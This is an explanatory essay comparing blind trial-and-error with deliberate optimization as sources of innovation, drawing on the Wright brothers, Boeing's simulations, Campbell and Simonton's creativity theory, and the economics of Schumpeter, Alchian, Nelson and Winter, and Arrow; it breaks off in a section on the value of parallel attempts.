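# Blind variation and selection versus deliberate optimization as sources of innovation

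## What separates blind search from deliberate optimization?

Innovation means creating new designs, methods and ideas that do a job better than the old ones. In one account, it comes from many independent attempts, most of which fail, with a market, an experiment or a critic selecting the few that succeed. In another, it comes from foresight, when someone models the options, predicts how each would perform and builds the best. Psychologists, economists, engineers and computer scientists have argued over the two accounts, often meaning different things by "blind" and "planned".

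Aircraft wings have come from both methods. By the autumn of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright had built two disappointing gliders. According to NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models*, the second produced only a third of the lift they had calculated from data published by Otto Lilienthal, an earlier glider builder. They turned to a wind tunnel with separate balances for lift and drag, and made between 100 and 200 model wings from strips of steel. After quick preliminary tests, they chose about 30 for closer study, changing one feature at a time, such as the wing's curvature or the ratio of its span to its depth from front to back. They never tested a model of the wing they flew in 1902. Wilbur wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that they had based it on the average performance of three models.

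A century later Boeing's engineers did much of this work by calculation. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solves the equations of airflow numerically, so engineers can estimate how a wing will behave before building it. Garrett (2006), in *Testimony of Michael Garrett*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Boeing had tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for its 767, in 1980, and only 11 for the 787. These are the company's own figures, and they vary between accounts. Boeing (2003) put the 767's count at "more than 50", and the Council on Competitiveness' case study *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009) gives seven wings for the 787. All three accounts show a steep fall. Boeing still used wind tunnels, though. Some flight conditions simulated poorly, as Garrett conceded, and Boeing used pressure readings from the tunnel models to calibrate its software.

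### Variation, selection, retention

The Wrights' procedure was a loop of variation, selection and retention. Variation produces different candidates, which in this case were the steel strips. Selection keeps some of them based on a test, which the Wrights ran on the two balances. Retention stores the results so that later candidates can build on them. The brothers used their measurements for the 1902 glider and again for the propellers of 1903.

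Writers in several fields have described this loop under different names. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* equates the philosopher Karl Popper's "trial and error-elimination" with the psychologist Donald Campbell's "blind variation and selective retention" and with "generate and test", which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used in their work on problem solving. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue that the loop can explain any case where one thing has come to fit another, including cases far outside biology.

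Deliberate optimization means using a model to predict how well designs will meet a stated objective, then choosing one before acting. An engineer who optimizes a wing might take fuel consumption as the objective, calculate it for each shape, and build the one with the lowest figure. In the extreme case, no trials are needed, as when a student puts three coefficients into the quadratic formula and gets the right roots.

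The word "blind" has caused the most trouble. Campbell argued in 1960 that all creative thought depends on blind trials, but he never defined the word exactly. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) quotes the two connotations he gave: trials arise independently of the conditions of the moment, and a correct trial is no more likely at one point in the series than at another. The core idea is that a person varies blindly when they produce candidates without knowing beforehand which will succeed.

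A search can therefore be blind without being random. The Wrights tried a regular series of curvatures, 1/12, 1/16 and 1/20, but still had to measure each one to learn what it did. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, counts such systematic scans and grids among the ways of producing blind variations, and admits that his earlier work wrongly equated "blind" with "random". Conversely, a chemist who picks at random from a shelf of catalysts that she knows all work is not searching blindly. Blind candidates also need not be equally likely, since habit can make one idea more likely to come up even when the searcher doesn't know that it is good.

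### Simonton's measure of sightedness

Sightedness is the degree to which the candidates likeliest to be tried are already known to be the good ones. Simonton, a psychologist who has defended and revised Campbell's theory since the 1980s, proposed a way to put a number on it. In Simonton's 2013 paper each idea has three quantities, all between 0 and 1, and all relative to the person doing the thinking:

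- *p*, the initial probability that the person will generate the idea;
- *u*, its utility, meaning how useful it finally proves;
- *v*, the person's prior knowledge of that utility, from 0 (ignorance) through an educated guess to 1 (certainty).

For a set of *k* ideas, sightedness is the average of the three-way products:

S = (1/k) × (p₁u₁v₁ + p₂u₂v₂ + … + pₖuₖvₖ)

Blindness is 1 − S. Suppose an engineer has three possible wings in mind, with these invented values:

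| Wing | p | u | v | p × u × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

The products add up to 0.36, so S = 0.36/3 = 0.12 and blindness is 0.88. This figure overstates the engineer's blindness, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which limits S to 1/*k* for a set of *k* ideas. Her score is 36% of the maximum for three ideas, 1/3. Simonton's scale runs up to 1, but a set can reach 1 only if it contains a single idea that the person is sure to produce and knows to be right. Scores for sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

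The third quantity, *v*, matters most in separating blind search from deliberate optimization. If *v* is zero for all three wings and the other values stay the same, the engineer still thinks of the best wing first six times in ten, but S falls to 0 because she has no grounds for her preference. Simonton gives the example of someone who always calls heads and often wins because the coin happens to be loaded towards heads, which makes her lucky rather than sighted.

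The formula works poorly for wing C. The engineer is nearly certain that C is useless, which is valuable knowledge, but C's utility of zero makes the product zero, so C counts as totally blind. Her knowledge can raise S only indirectly, if it leads her to shift attention from C to A. Simonton's 2022 revision avoids the problem by making blindness depend on *v* alone, so C, with a *v* of 0.9, would hardly count as blind.

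Some critics reject a scale of blindness. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argued that blindness has no degrees, because a variation is either undirected or directed, more or less strongly, by knowledge of its value. Simonton replied that even eyesight has degrees of blindness. The scale is more useful for most practical purposes, because engineers and firms nearly always know something about what they are trying.

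The formula cannot show that blind search produces better innovations. Simonton also defines an idea's creativity as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), the product of its improbability, usefulness and surprise. He correctly derives that highly creative ideas cannot be highly sighted, but this follows from his including surprise in the definition of creativity. A wing that engineers had calculated with complete confidence would score zero for creativity even if it were the best wing in the world. Someone who wants better wings, medicines or programs needs to know which method finds useful ones and what resources it requires.

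### Three distinctions that the debate merges

"Blind search" and "deliberate optimization" sound like opposite ends of one line. At least three separate choices lie behind them.

Generation can be blind or sighted, a difference Simonton's formula is meant to measure. Separately, one person, firm or machine may choose what to try, or many may choose independently. Selection can take place inside a model or in the world. Internal selection, which Campbell called "vicarious", rejects candidates in thought, calculation or simulation. External selection rejects them by trying them out, through experiments, users, or profit and loss. The boundary is not sharp, since the Wrights' steel strips were miniature stand-ins for a glider but also real objects in moving air.

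The choices combine freely.

| Example | How candidates arise | Who decides | Where bad candidates fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory screens compounds for a drug without knowing which will work | Blind | One | In the world, at the laboratory bench |
| Rival aircraft makers each simulate their wings before building any | Mostly sighted | Many | In models first, then in tunnels and the market |
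| One AI system breeds programs by altering copies of earlier ones | Largely blind | One | In a computer, where an evaluator (a scoring program) rejects them |
| Inventors tinker in separate workshops and sell what works | Blind | Many | In the world |
| A physicist runs through one thought experiment after another | Largely blind | One | In thought |
| A planning office calculates the best bridge from well-tested equations | Sighted | One | In a model |

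The drug laboratory and the tinkering inventors both search blindly, but only the inventors form a market. The AI system has many candidates but a single decision-maker, so a search can involve many variants without involving rivals. Another choice is whether to pursue several approaches one after another or all at once, which is called parallel search. A single firm with enough staff can search in parallel as well as a whole industry can.

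Because the choices are separate, evidence about one settles little about the others. Boeing's fall from 77 tunnel wings to 11 is good evidence that selection moved from the tunnel to the computer, but weak evidence that Boeing stopped generating and testing designs. Ball (2008), in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, charts the same fall alongside a rise in simulation runs to 4 and then 60 times the base level. One wing can need many runs, so the chart does not prove that engineers considered 60 times as many wings, but they clearly did a great deal of testing by computer. By Garrett's account, Boeing's engineers chose the "chevrons" that quieten the 787's engines in the same way, simulating numerous shapes and settling on the quietest before any acoustic test.

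The same figures don't show whether the world needs more than one aircraft maker. Ball told the Council on Competitiveness that most of Boeing's competitors also had high-performance computers, and that the companies were now racing to make discoveries first. An industry can be full of careful planners and still have many decision-makers. If each planner confidently backs a different wing, at most one has picked the best, and confidence is not the prior knowledge that *v* is meant to represent. If they all rely on the same simplified equations of airflow, they may all be wrong about the same wing. Attempts that tend to fail together because they share an assumption, a method or a source are correlated, and people can learn less from ten correlated attempts than from three independent ones.

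Arguments from psychology do not carry over to markets either. Campbell's theory and Simonton's three quantities concern trials within one person's head. Even if every inventor thinks by blind trial, one inventor with plenty of time might do as well as a hundred competitors. And if an industry of rivals outperforms a monopoly, that does not show whether the rivals' ideas were blind, since rivalry may have made their managers work harder.

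### Risk, deep uncertainty and exploration

How far calculation can replace trial depends on what the person calculating knows. Under risk, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as with a fair die, while under deep uncertainty the outcomes or their probabilities are unknown. The Wrights' trouble with their early gliders was closer to deep uncertainty. According to NASA, their wind tunnel tests later confirmed that Lilienthal's data were accurate within the limits of his instrument, but the data did not apply to a wing of a different shape. The brothers could not have used the data to estimate the probability of that mistake.

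A second pair of terms concerns what to do with the knowledge at hand. Exploitation means using the option that currently looks best. Exploration means trying an option of doubtful value in order to learn about it. (Simonton uses "exploration" in another sense, for a search in which nobody knows whether any candidate will work.)

Suppose a firm will build ten aircraft models in turn. Its usual wing saves 5% of fuel. A new shape has a 30% chance of saving 12% and a 70% chance of saving nothing, and one trial will reveal which. For a single model, the new shape's expected saving is 3.6%, so the firm should keep the old wing. Over ten models, the old wing saves a total of 50 percentage points. Trying the new shape on the first model saves an average of 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 45 = 67.5 points, because the firm can use what it learned to choose the better wing for the other nine.

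A firm that does this calculation is optimizing deliberately, and the result shows that it should experiment. An agent with foresight can therefore explore too. But the calculation depends on the 30% figure, which no one can supply with any authority under deep uncertainty. People will guess differently, and some will leave out the new shape because they haven't thought of it.

If an agent could simulate most variants before building any, and could redesign itself based on the results, would it still gain from rivals who search independently, or could it do all their searching itself?

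## Why did Campbell and Popper think new knowledge must start from blind trials?

An agent with a good enough simulator might seem to have no use for blind trials. Donald Campbell's argument implies that it would still need them, because its foresight would itself be the product of earlier trials. He set out the argument in 1960 and extended it in 1974, when he coined the term "evolutionary epistemology", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. (Epistemology is the theory of knowledge.) He restated it in his last paper, which *Evolution and Cognition* (1997) published after his death. The reasoning has five steps:

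1. Between the first virus-like organisms and a modern physicist, knowledge has grown enormously. Much of that growth went beyond anything the knowers could have deduced from what they already knew.
2. Someone who takes a step knowing that it will succeed is only using knowledge already in hand.
3. So whoever takes a step that adds to knowledge takes it without knowing that it will succeed. The successful explorations start out as blind as the failures, and the environment decides between them.
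4. People and animals do have shortcuts that steer them towards good options, such as eyesight and habit. These shortcuts contain knowledge, so earlier blind trials must have produced them.
5. Each shortcut also runs on trial and error of its own, with cheap trials in place of costly ones.

Foresight can therefore shorten a search, but it can never remove blindness at the edge of what people know. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds will cure a disease. A chemist who tests them in arbitrary order needs 500.5 tests on average to find it. If a correct theory lets her rule out 990 of them, the average falls to 5.5, but she still doesn't know which of the last ten to pick. Simonton gives an example from the discovery of DNA's structure, when James Watson used models to work out how the four bases lined up. Watson knew that one of four available combinations had to fit, so each had about one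 chance in four. Chargaff's rules, on the proportions of the bases, would have narrowed the choice further, but Watson did not use them.

The argument is sound as a claim about certainty, since nobody can already know the result of a trial that teaches them something new. But the third step goes further by treating successful and failed explorations alike. If the chemist's theory gives one of the ten compounds a 60% chance of working, she knows before any test that it is much more likely to work than the others. She needs the test only to learn what the theory left uncertain. Campbell's premises don't establish how much is usually left uncertain, and so how much blind trial an inventor needs.

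### Cheaper substitutes for trial

Campbell arranged the shortcuts in a hierarchy of eleven levels, with genetic adaptation at the bottom and science at the top. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, explains the idea with a blind man trying to leave an unfamiliar house. Using only his hands, he has to grope along the walls and may fall down the stairs. A cane lets him probe the space ahead at less risk. An infrared device that turned distance into a musical tone would let him search the whole room from where he stood. Each tool replaces risky or slow trials with safer or quicker ones, but he still has to point it in various directions without knowing where the door is.

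At the lowest level, the trials are whole organisms, and the failures die. One level up, the bacterium *E. coli* swims straight ahead while conditions improve and tumbles into a random new direction when they don't. It has no memory, so it may set off again in the direction that has just failed. Higher up, a bat finds its way out of a cave by sending out sound instead of flying into the walls. Campbell counted vision as a shortcut of the same kind, though he admitted that most people would find this hard to accept.

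Thought comes next. A person who wants to fit a piano into her living room can look around it and imagine moving the furniture. In the piano shop, she has to do this from memory, so remembering a wall as longer than it is will spoil the plan. Above individual thought, Campbell placed learning from other people's trials, as when a scout finds a pass blocked and saves the rest of the band the journey. Then came language, the accumulation of culture, and finally science. Each level depends on those below it. For example, people can rely on their eyes because animals whose eyes regularly misled them left fewer descendants.

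Karl Popper reached a similar view from the logic of science. A general theory covers cases that nobody has observed, so no collection of observations can prove it, and scientists have to guess first and test afterwards. Popper thought that creatures able to put their guesses into words have an advantage, because they can test and reject a wrong guess without risking their lives, while an animal that acts on a wrong expectation might die.

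The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a hierarchy of four kinds of creature, all of which generate and test but differ in how much a mistake harms them. Darwinian creatures carry fixed designs, and natural selection kills off the bad ones. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat those that bring a reward. Popperian creatures try actions first in an inner model of the world, where an otherwise fatal mistake does them no harm. Gregorian creatures, at the top of the hierarchy and named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, stock that inner model with tools other people have made, above all words. Boeing's engineers acted as Gregorian creatures when they rejected wings by solving equations on a computer.

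Past trials save later effort only if someone stores the results. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) imagined a catastrophe that destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's knowledge of how to use them. If the libraries survive and people can still learn from them, civilization may recover after much suffering. If the libraries are destroyed too, Popper thought, civilization will not re-emerge for many millennia. In Campbell's terms, the survivors would have to repeat the trials.

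### The case for guided thought

Some discoveries do not look like trial and error. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler discussed a puzzle in which a rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circumference, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal joining the other two corners. Drawing the second diagonal solves the puzzle, because that line is a radius of the circle and a rectangle's diagonals are equal. Köhler wondered why people think of drawing this line before they can know what it will reveal. Cziko answers that the mind tries several ways of regrouping the figure until one works. But a person who knows some geometry has few lines worth trying, and may well try the right one first.

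The psychologist Robert Sternberg, the philosopher Paul Thagard and Kronfeldner have objected that "blind" is the wrong word, because goals, expertise and analogies direct the making of ideas from the outset. Campbell's answer to this objection, which Cziko quotes, was that he had "no doubt" that most hypotheses are wise, but that their wisdom reflects knowledge already achieved and cannot explain the further advance. This is fair when an analogy is extended to something unknown, because someone still has to find out whether the likeness holds. But some analogies are better guides than others, and it is often reasonable to expect a likeness that has held in five respects to hold in a sixth.

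Simonton's reply relies on his scale of sightedness, on which an idea can be partly guided and partly blind. In one of his numerical examples, an idea scores 0.25 for both sightedness and creativity, and he suspects that a good deal of creative work happens at about this level. He thereby concedes much of what the critics wanted. They still disagree about how much guidance inventors typically have, which will differ between a chemist with a good theory and one without.

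Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, argues that if ideas improve because the thinker generates better ones, selection does not explain the improvement. Human memory links items that share features, so a creative person can come up with a few promising ideas without producing hundreds of bad ones. She was criticizing a theory modelled on natural selection, which treats variation as random. Simonton had himself compared the theory to natural selection, but in 2022 he called the comparison a mistake and pointed out that Campbell's 1960 article did not cite Darwin. Gabora's question about how much selection explains still applies, though, because theory contributed far more than testing in the example of the 1,000 compounds.

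Gabora's other objection is that the standard for judging ideas changes as the work proceeds. Picasso left 45 numbered and dated sketches for *Guernica*, and Simonton took the false starts and backtracking among them as evidence of blind search. One sketch shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder, an idea Picasso dropped. Gabora argues that making this sketch would have changed his conception of the whole painting, so that he judged the next sketch by a different standard. If every idea changes the standard for the next one, no two ideas compete under the same standard.

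This is a serious difficulty, because Campbell listed "a consistent selection process" among the conditions for his theory. His account fits best where the test stays the same while the candidates change. The Wrights' balances, for example, measured the lift of the thirtieth model wing exactly as they had measured the first, whatever the brothers had learned in between. But standards in engineering can shift too, as when a firm learns from a failed prototype that its customers care more about range than speed.

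### Could any evidence count against the thesis?

If "new knowledge" means knowledge that nobody could have foreseen, then it arises blindly by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. In *Without Miracles*, Cziko quotes a commentator who denied that Campbell's thesis is true by definition, because one can imagine worlds where people gain knowledge through prayer or meditation. The same commentator contrasted the thesis with an old philosophical view that a passive mind absorbs knowledge directly. Campbell's thesis therefore does rule out some ways of gaining knowledge. But the critics who stress expertise and analogy don't rely on prayer or passive absorption, so this defence doesn't answer them.

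Cziko uses Campbell's premises to predict that whenever a system comes to fit its surroundings better, close study should uncover mechanisms of variation, selection and retention. Immunologists found such mechanisms in the body, which makes a great variety of antibodies and multiplies the ones that happen to bind to an invader. This is impressive support for Campbell in biology, but it is little evidence of how engineers think. Cziko reports that Campbell never ran psychological experiments on his theory of thought and admitted that it would be very hard to test.

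Simonton presents the theory as both a philosophical proposition and a psychological hypothesis in his slides *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021). The psychological hypothesis is easier to test. He concedes that his definitions make the theory look like a tautology, but proposes checking notebooks, drafts and sketches for two signs of blind search. Creators should produce many useless ideas, and quality should rise and fall from one idea to the next instead of climbing steadily. If highly creative people usually got their best idea at the first attempt, he says, the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity. He wants a large, representative sample of documented cases, since single cases cannot confirm the theory. These tests make the theory falsifiable, but they only bear on what creative people usually do, while Campbell made a claim about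 every genuine increase in knowledge.

### Two readings of the Wrights' wing

How we interpret the Wrights' work of 1901 and 1902 depends on what counts as a trial. On Campbell's reading, the brothers made so many model wings because they didn't know how any of them would perform. They had used Lilienthal's data, which came from his own earlier trials, as a shortcut, but it proved unreliable for them. Cziko warns that any such shortcut is a constraint that may not work in the future, even if it worked well in the past. The 1902 wing was another conjecture, which the brothers could test only by flying it.

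On the reading that the search was guided, most of the steel strips were never candidates for the aircraft. The brothers used them to learn how lift and drag depended on a wing's shape, and inferred the design of the 1902 wing from those measurements. Applying wing measurements to propellers was also an inference, because they had to treat a propeller blade as a wing travelling in a circle, which is the sort of analogy the critics have in mind.

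Simonton's two signs do not settle whether the brothers searched blindly. They made many models that they never used, which looks like blind search, but a model with poor lift was not a failure if they made it to measure its lift. And no one would expect quality to rise steadily across a series of curvatures that they had chosen beforehand.

Campbell's reading better explains how the brothers learned about lift, since they had to put each model in moving air to get its numbers, but the critics better explain how they got from those models to a wing they hadn't tested. The brothers could use an average of three models because small changes of shape affected lift predictably. Otherwise, they would have had to keep building wings until one flew well.

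### How simulation selects

In Campbell's account, an engineer who simulates wings is still selecting among trials. Simulated trials cost little and endanger nobody, but they can rule out a wing only for reasons that the simulator's makers built into it. The makers got those reasons from earlier measurements, either directly or through a theory that had survived tests. If the program underestimates the drag of a certain shape, running it on a million wings will not correct the error, and the engineer will probably choose the wing that benefits most from it.

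Campbell worried about a similar problem in science. He compared knowledge to a mosaic of a street. The picture depends on the size of the stones and the colour of the cement as well as on the street itself, and the artist can reduce the influence of these materials but never eliminate it. Selection can also favour a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as its ability to hold a group together. Campbell noted that variation, selection and reproduction described his relatives' Appalachian churches as well as they described a laboratory. Selection improves people's knowledge of wings only to the extent that actual airflow determines, at some stage, which ideas survive.

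Selection also needs a wide range of hypotheses to work on. Campbell suggested in 1960 that people thoroughly exposed to two or more cultures have an advantage in producing that range. He was describing variety in one person's thinking, and his argument doesn't settle whether a single person or firm can produce as much variety as many competitors.

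## Why do Schumpeter and the evolutionary economists credit rival firms with innovation?

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that new ways of doing business come from people who break with routine. According to the New York Review of Books' *Joseph Schumpeter*, his early work described an economy that ran in an unchanging "circular flow" until entrepreneurs disturbed it. In Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the entrepreneur's job is to take an untried possibility and carry it through, even when others refuse to finance it or buy the result. Entrepreneurs can do this without inventing anything themselves.

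In his chapter on *Creative Destruction*, Schumpeter (1950) complained that economists paid too much attention to price competition. Shops in one neighbourhood may stick to the same habits for years without undercutting each other. The threat to them comes from department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets. He called this process creative destruction, because new products and methods keep ruining firms that depend on the old ones. He concluded that an economy which always makes the best use of its resources may do worse in the long run than one which never does, because some waste may be a condition of faster progress.

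The American car industry shows how much waste Schumpeter had in mind. Many firms still entered after the easy profits ended in about 1916, but most of them had gone by 1925. Three companies eventually made over 80% of sales. Investors paid for failures like these. According to Schumpeter, even in the prosperous 1920s about half of American corporations lost money, broke even, or earned too little to have attracted investment if anyone had foreseen the results. He thought a few spectacular successes lured people into funding the rest.

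### The prediction that planning would replace entrepreneurs

In the same book, Schumpeter predicted that entrepreneurs would become obsolete. He thought that teams of trained specialists were making innovation routine, because they could calculate many things that once took a flash of genius. He compared the entrepreneur to a general like Napoleon, who had to be present on his battlefields, and argued that office work was replacing that kind of personal command. Boeing's move from wind tunnels to computers fits the prediction well.

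Many economists have concluded that Schumpeter admired entrepreneurs early on and later came to trust large corporations. Langlois (2026), an economist who has long disputed this, argues that Schumpeter kept the same view and was describing a change in capitalism. Langlois points out that the 1934 English edition of *The Theory of Economic Development* already contains the prediction and the comparison to military commanders. The two passages are so alike that Langlois is probably right.

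Langlois also thinks the prediction was wrong. Schumpeter had observed that until the end of the eighteenth century doctors did almost nothing to isolate smallpox patients. Despite generations of experience, they had not learned what science later explained. Langlois accepts that science sometimes succeeds where trial and error fails, but denies that it can generally replace knowledge of particular times and places, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Boeing's software can calculate the drag of a wing, for example, but not how many airlines will want an aircraft of a given size in fifteen years. Schumpeter was right about the parts of innovation for which engineers have a reliable model, but firms still have to bet on the rest.

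### How a market can select without foresight

The American economist Armen Alchian asked what would happen if nobody in a market had any foresight. When the future is uncertain, each choice a manager faces has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap, so she cannot know which choice will earn the most. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that a firm can survive without finding that choice, as long as it makes a profit, whether through insight or luck.

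He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the cars on that road are still moving. An onlooker might praise those drivers for their foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the drivers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route.

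Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Judging whether a century-old company survived by luck would require knowing how many companies started out and what risks they took.

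Alchian thought that real managers don't act at random but copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and sometimes innovate by copying badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. A single firm learns slowly by trial and error when conditions keep changing, because it can't tell whether its new method or the new conditions caused this year's result. A market can do better because many firms try different things under the same conditions.

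This argument requires firms to differ, and imitation makes them more alike. If every firm copies the others, they may all miss a better method. Competition can also select only among methods that firms have tried, so the winning method may still be a poor one. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing.

### Nelson and Winter's firms

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the comparison with evolution into detailed models of an industry. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, replaced the textbook firm, which calculates its best option, with one that follows routines. Their account has three steps:

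1. Each firm inherits routines from its own past. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as testing a wing or setting a price. Much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which staff have but cannot fully write down. Routines therefore persist, and rivals find them hard to copy exactly.
2. Search supplies variation. A firm with poor results looks for a better routine, and chance partly determines what it finds.
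3. Profit and loss select. Profitable firms invest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink and may close. The routines of the profitable firms therefore account for more and more of the industry's output.

Suppose two firms start with $100 million of capital each. One has a routine that earns 10% a year, which it reinvests, and the other loses 5% a year. After ten years, the first has about $259 million and the second about $60 million. The better routine's share of the industry's capital has risen from 50% to 81%, although neither firm has changed its methods. If the losing firm's managers search for a better routine and find one, the industry improves faster.

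The analogy to biology is loose. Firms grow instead of having offspring, and they look for improvements when they are in trouble, whereas organisms don't mutate because they need to. The firms' search is only partly blind, because managers may know what is going wrong without knowing which change will fix it. The arithmetic also works without separate owners. A head office could get the same result by moving capital every year from its losing division to its winning one, so the case for rival firms depends on what else they supply.

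### Five functions of a market

A market with many firms can perform five functions for innovation:

1. **Different bets.** Separate owners can back approaches that other people have rejected, without getting their permission.
2. **Funders who stake their own money.** People who finance a bad idea bear the loss, which gives them a reason to examine it carefully.
3. **Judgment by users.** Customers decide whether a product is worth its price, whatever its designers think of it.
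4. **Exit of failures.** Firms that keep losing money shrink or close, releasing staff and equipment, even if their managers still believe in the plan.
5. **Incentive.** The hope of profit and the fear of losing business make people work harder and invest more in new ideas.

An organization can have some features of competition between firms without the others. In a comment published with Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, described how the US Army Air Corps bought combat aircraft before the Second World War. It announced a competition that any company could enter by building prototypes, usually one to three, with its own money. The Air Corps flew them all at Dayton and gave the winner a production contract. The losers lost the money they had invested. The buyer was a government,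 but the competition had different designs, private money at risk, a test by the user, a way of dropping failures and a prize.

By the time Hitch wrote, developing a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, and companies usually competed with drawings. The government generally reimbursed them even for preparing the designs, so they risked almost nothing. The Air Force still had different designs to choose from, but it chose a winner before any of them had flown. Hitch thought that companies exaggerated what their designs could do and that the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic. He gave no figures comparing the aircraft the two systems produced, so we can't tell from his account how much the Air Force lost by the change.

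### Why incentive is different from search

Kenneth Arrow isolated the fifth function in a paper comparing a monopolist whom no newcomer can challenge with an outside inventor who licenses an invention to competing firms. Suppose customers will buy 100 − *p* units of a product at a price of *p* dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. The monopolist does best by charging $80 and selling 20 units, for a profit of $400. If an invention cut the unit cost to $50, the monopolist would charge $75 and sell 25 units, for a profit of $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it.

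If many firms compete instead, they sell 40 units at cost, for $60 each. The outside inventor can charge them a royalty of $10 a unit, equal to their saving, and collect $400. If the invention costs $300 to develop, the outside inventor will develop it but the monopolist will not. The monopolist gains less because it makes the saving on fewer units and because some of its new profit merely replaces profit it already had, which economists call the replacement effect.

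A larger invention shows the replacement effect on its own. If the cost falls to $10, either the monopolist or the inventor would earn the most by charging $55, for a profit of $2,025. But the monopolist was already making $400, so it gains only $1,625.

Everyone in this example already knows what the invention will cost and what it will do, and each case has only one possible inventor, so no one is searching for anything. A $100 government bonus for the smaller invention would get the monopolist to go ahead without any rival. And a monopolist could pay ten teams to try ten approaches and still have too little reason to use what they found. So evidence that competition makes firms innovate more is not by itself evidence that an industry needs many independent searchers.

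Schumpeter argued that a large firm has no more reason than a socialist manager to protect its old machines, because the money it spent on them is already gone. He was right about the machines, but Arrow's monopolist has less reason to innovate because the innovation would replace profit it is already making. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse, giving the monopolist the stronger incentive, when the innovation is a new product that sells alongside the old one. In the paper's main model, the monopolist has more to gain than a newcomer that has to compete with the old product's seller if the new product is of higher quality, and less otherwise.

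### Does more competition bring more patents?

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested the relationship between competition and innovation using 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted each industry's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital, so a score of 1 meant that firms were selling at cost. Across 354 yearly observations of industries, patenting followed an upside-down U, rising with competition up to a score of about 0.95, or a margin of 5%, and then falling.

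Successful innovation can change how competitive an industry is, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The economists therefore used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatizations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape.

They explained it with two opposing effects. Suppose a firm ahead of its rival makes $100, a firm behind makes nothing, and level firms make $40 each if they compete gently or $10 each if they compete fiercely. Fierce competition raises a level firm's reward for pulling ahead from $60 to $90, but it cuts a trailing firm's reward for catching up from $40 to $10. When competition is weak, firms spend most of their time level, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm is usually behind and has little reason to catch up.

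The evidence for the curve is limited. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and when Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead, with a much smaller sample, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant. A straight line through the patent data would slope upwards, as in earlier work. The theory covers only firms' incentive to innovate. Every industry in the model has exactly two firms, and competition increases when they collude less, so the model can't show how many firms searching for innovations an industry needs.

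### Profitable is not the same as best

Market selection favours what is profitable, which may differ from what is most useful. In the example of the large invention, the price falls from $60 to $55, which is worth about $212 to customers, but the inventor cannot collect that money. If the invention cost $2,100 to develop, no inventor would pay for it, although its total benefit would be about $2,237. Arrow concluded that markets are probably biased against major inventions. He expected them to neglect basic research even more, because its results are useful mainly to other researchers, who seldom pay for them. Schumpeter admitted that creative destruction can also close firms that would have been useful had they survived one bad spell.

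Rivalry also gives firms reason to keep their findings secret. Arrow thought research on an uncertain problem should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results come in, with each decision based on everything learned from all the projects. A large corporation with many small projects can share findings among them and absorb the failures, acting as its own insurance company. Arrow thought even this was an imperfect answer to the risk.

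Large firms have produced a good deal of innovation. Langlois concedes that many important ideas have come from corporate laboratories, though he credits them with only a few innovations. Schumpeter called big business the most powerful engine of progress and pointed to the Aluminum Company of America, the only seller of primary aluminum in its market. Between 1890 and 1929, the company's price fell to about 12% of its original level and its output rose from 30 to 103,400 metric tons.

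But a large firm may still have rivals, or fear that it soon will. Schumpeter thought the threat of new competitors kept the three big carmakers improving their cars. The aluminium company is a better test of how a single firm behaves, but we can't tell from its record what several firms would have done in the same years. Schumpeter complained that his critics simply assumed competitors would have cut costs just as well, but he had no evidence that they would have done worse.

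## How much is an extra parallel attempt worth?

An industry with ten laboratories working on the same problem pays for ten attempts and may need only one success. Whether the other nine are a waste depends on how often attempts fail, whether they tend to fail for the same reason, and how much a success is worth.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

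1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a success is worth *V* and a second success adds nothing, the *n*th attempt matters only when it succeeds and all the earlier ones have failed. Its expected value is therefore

V × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

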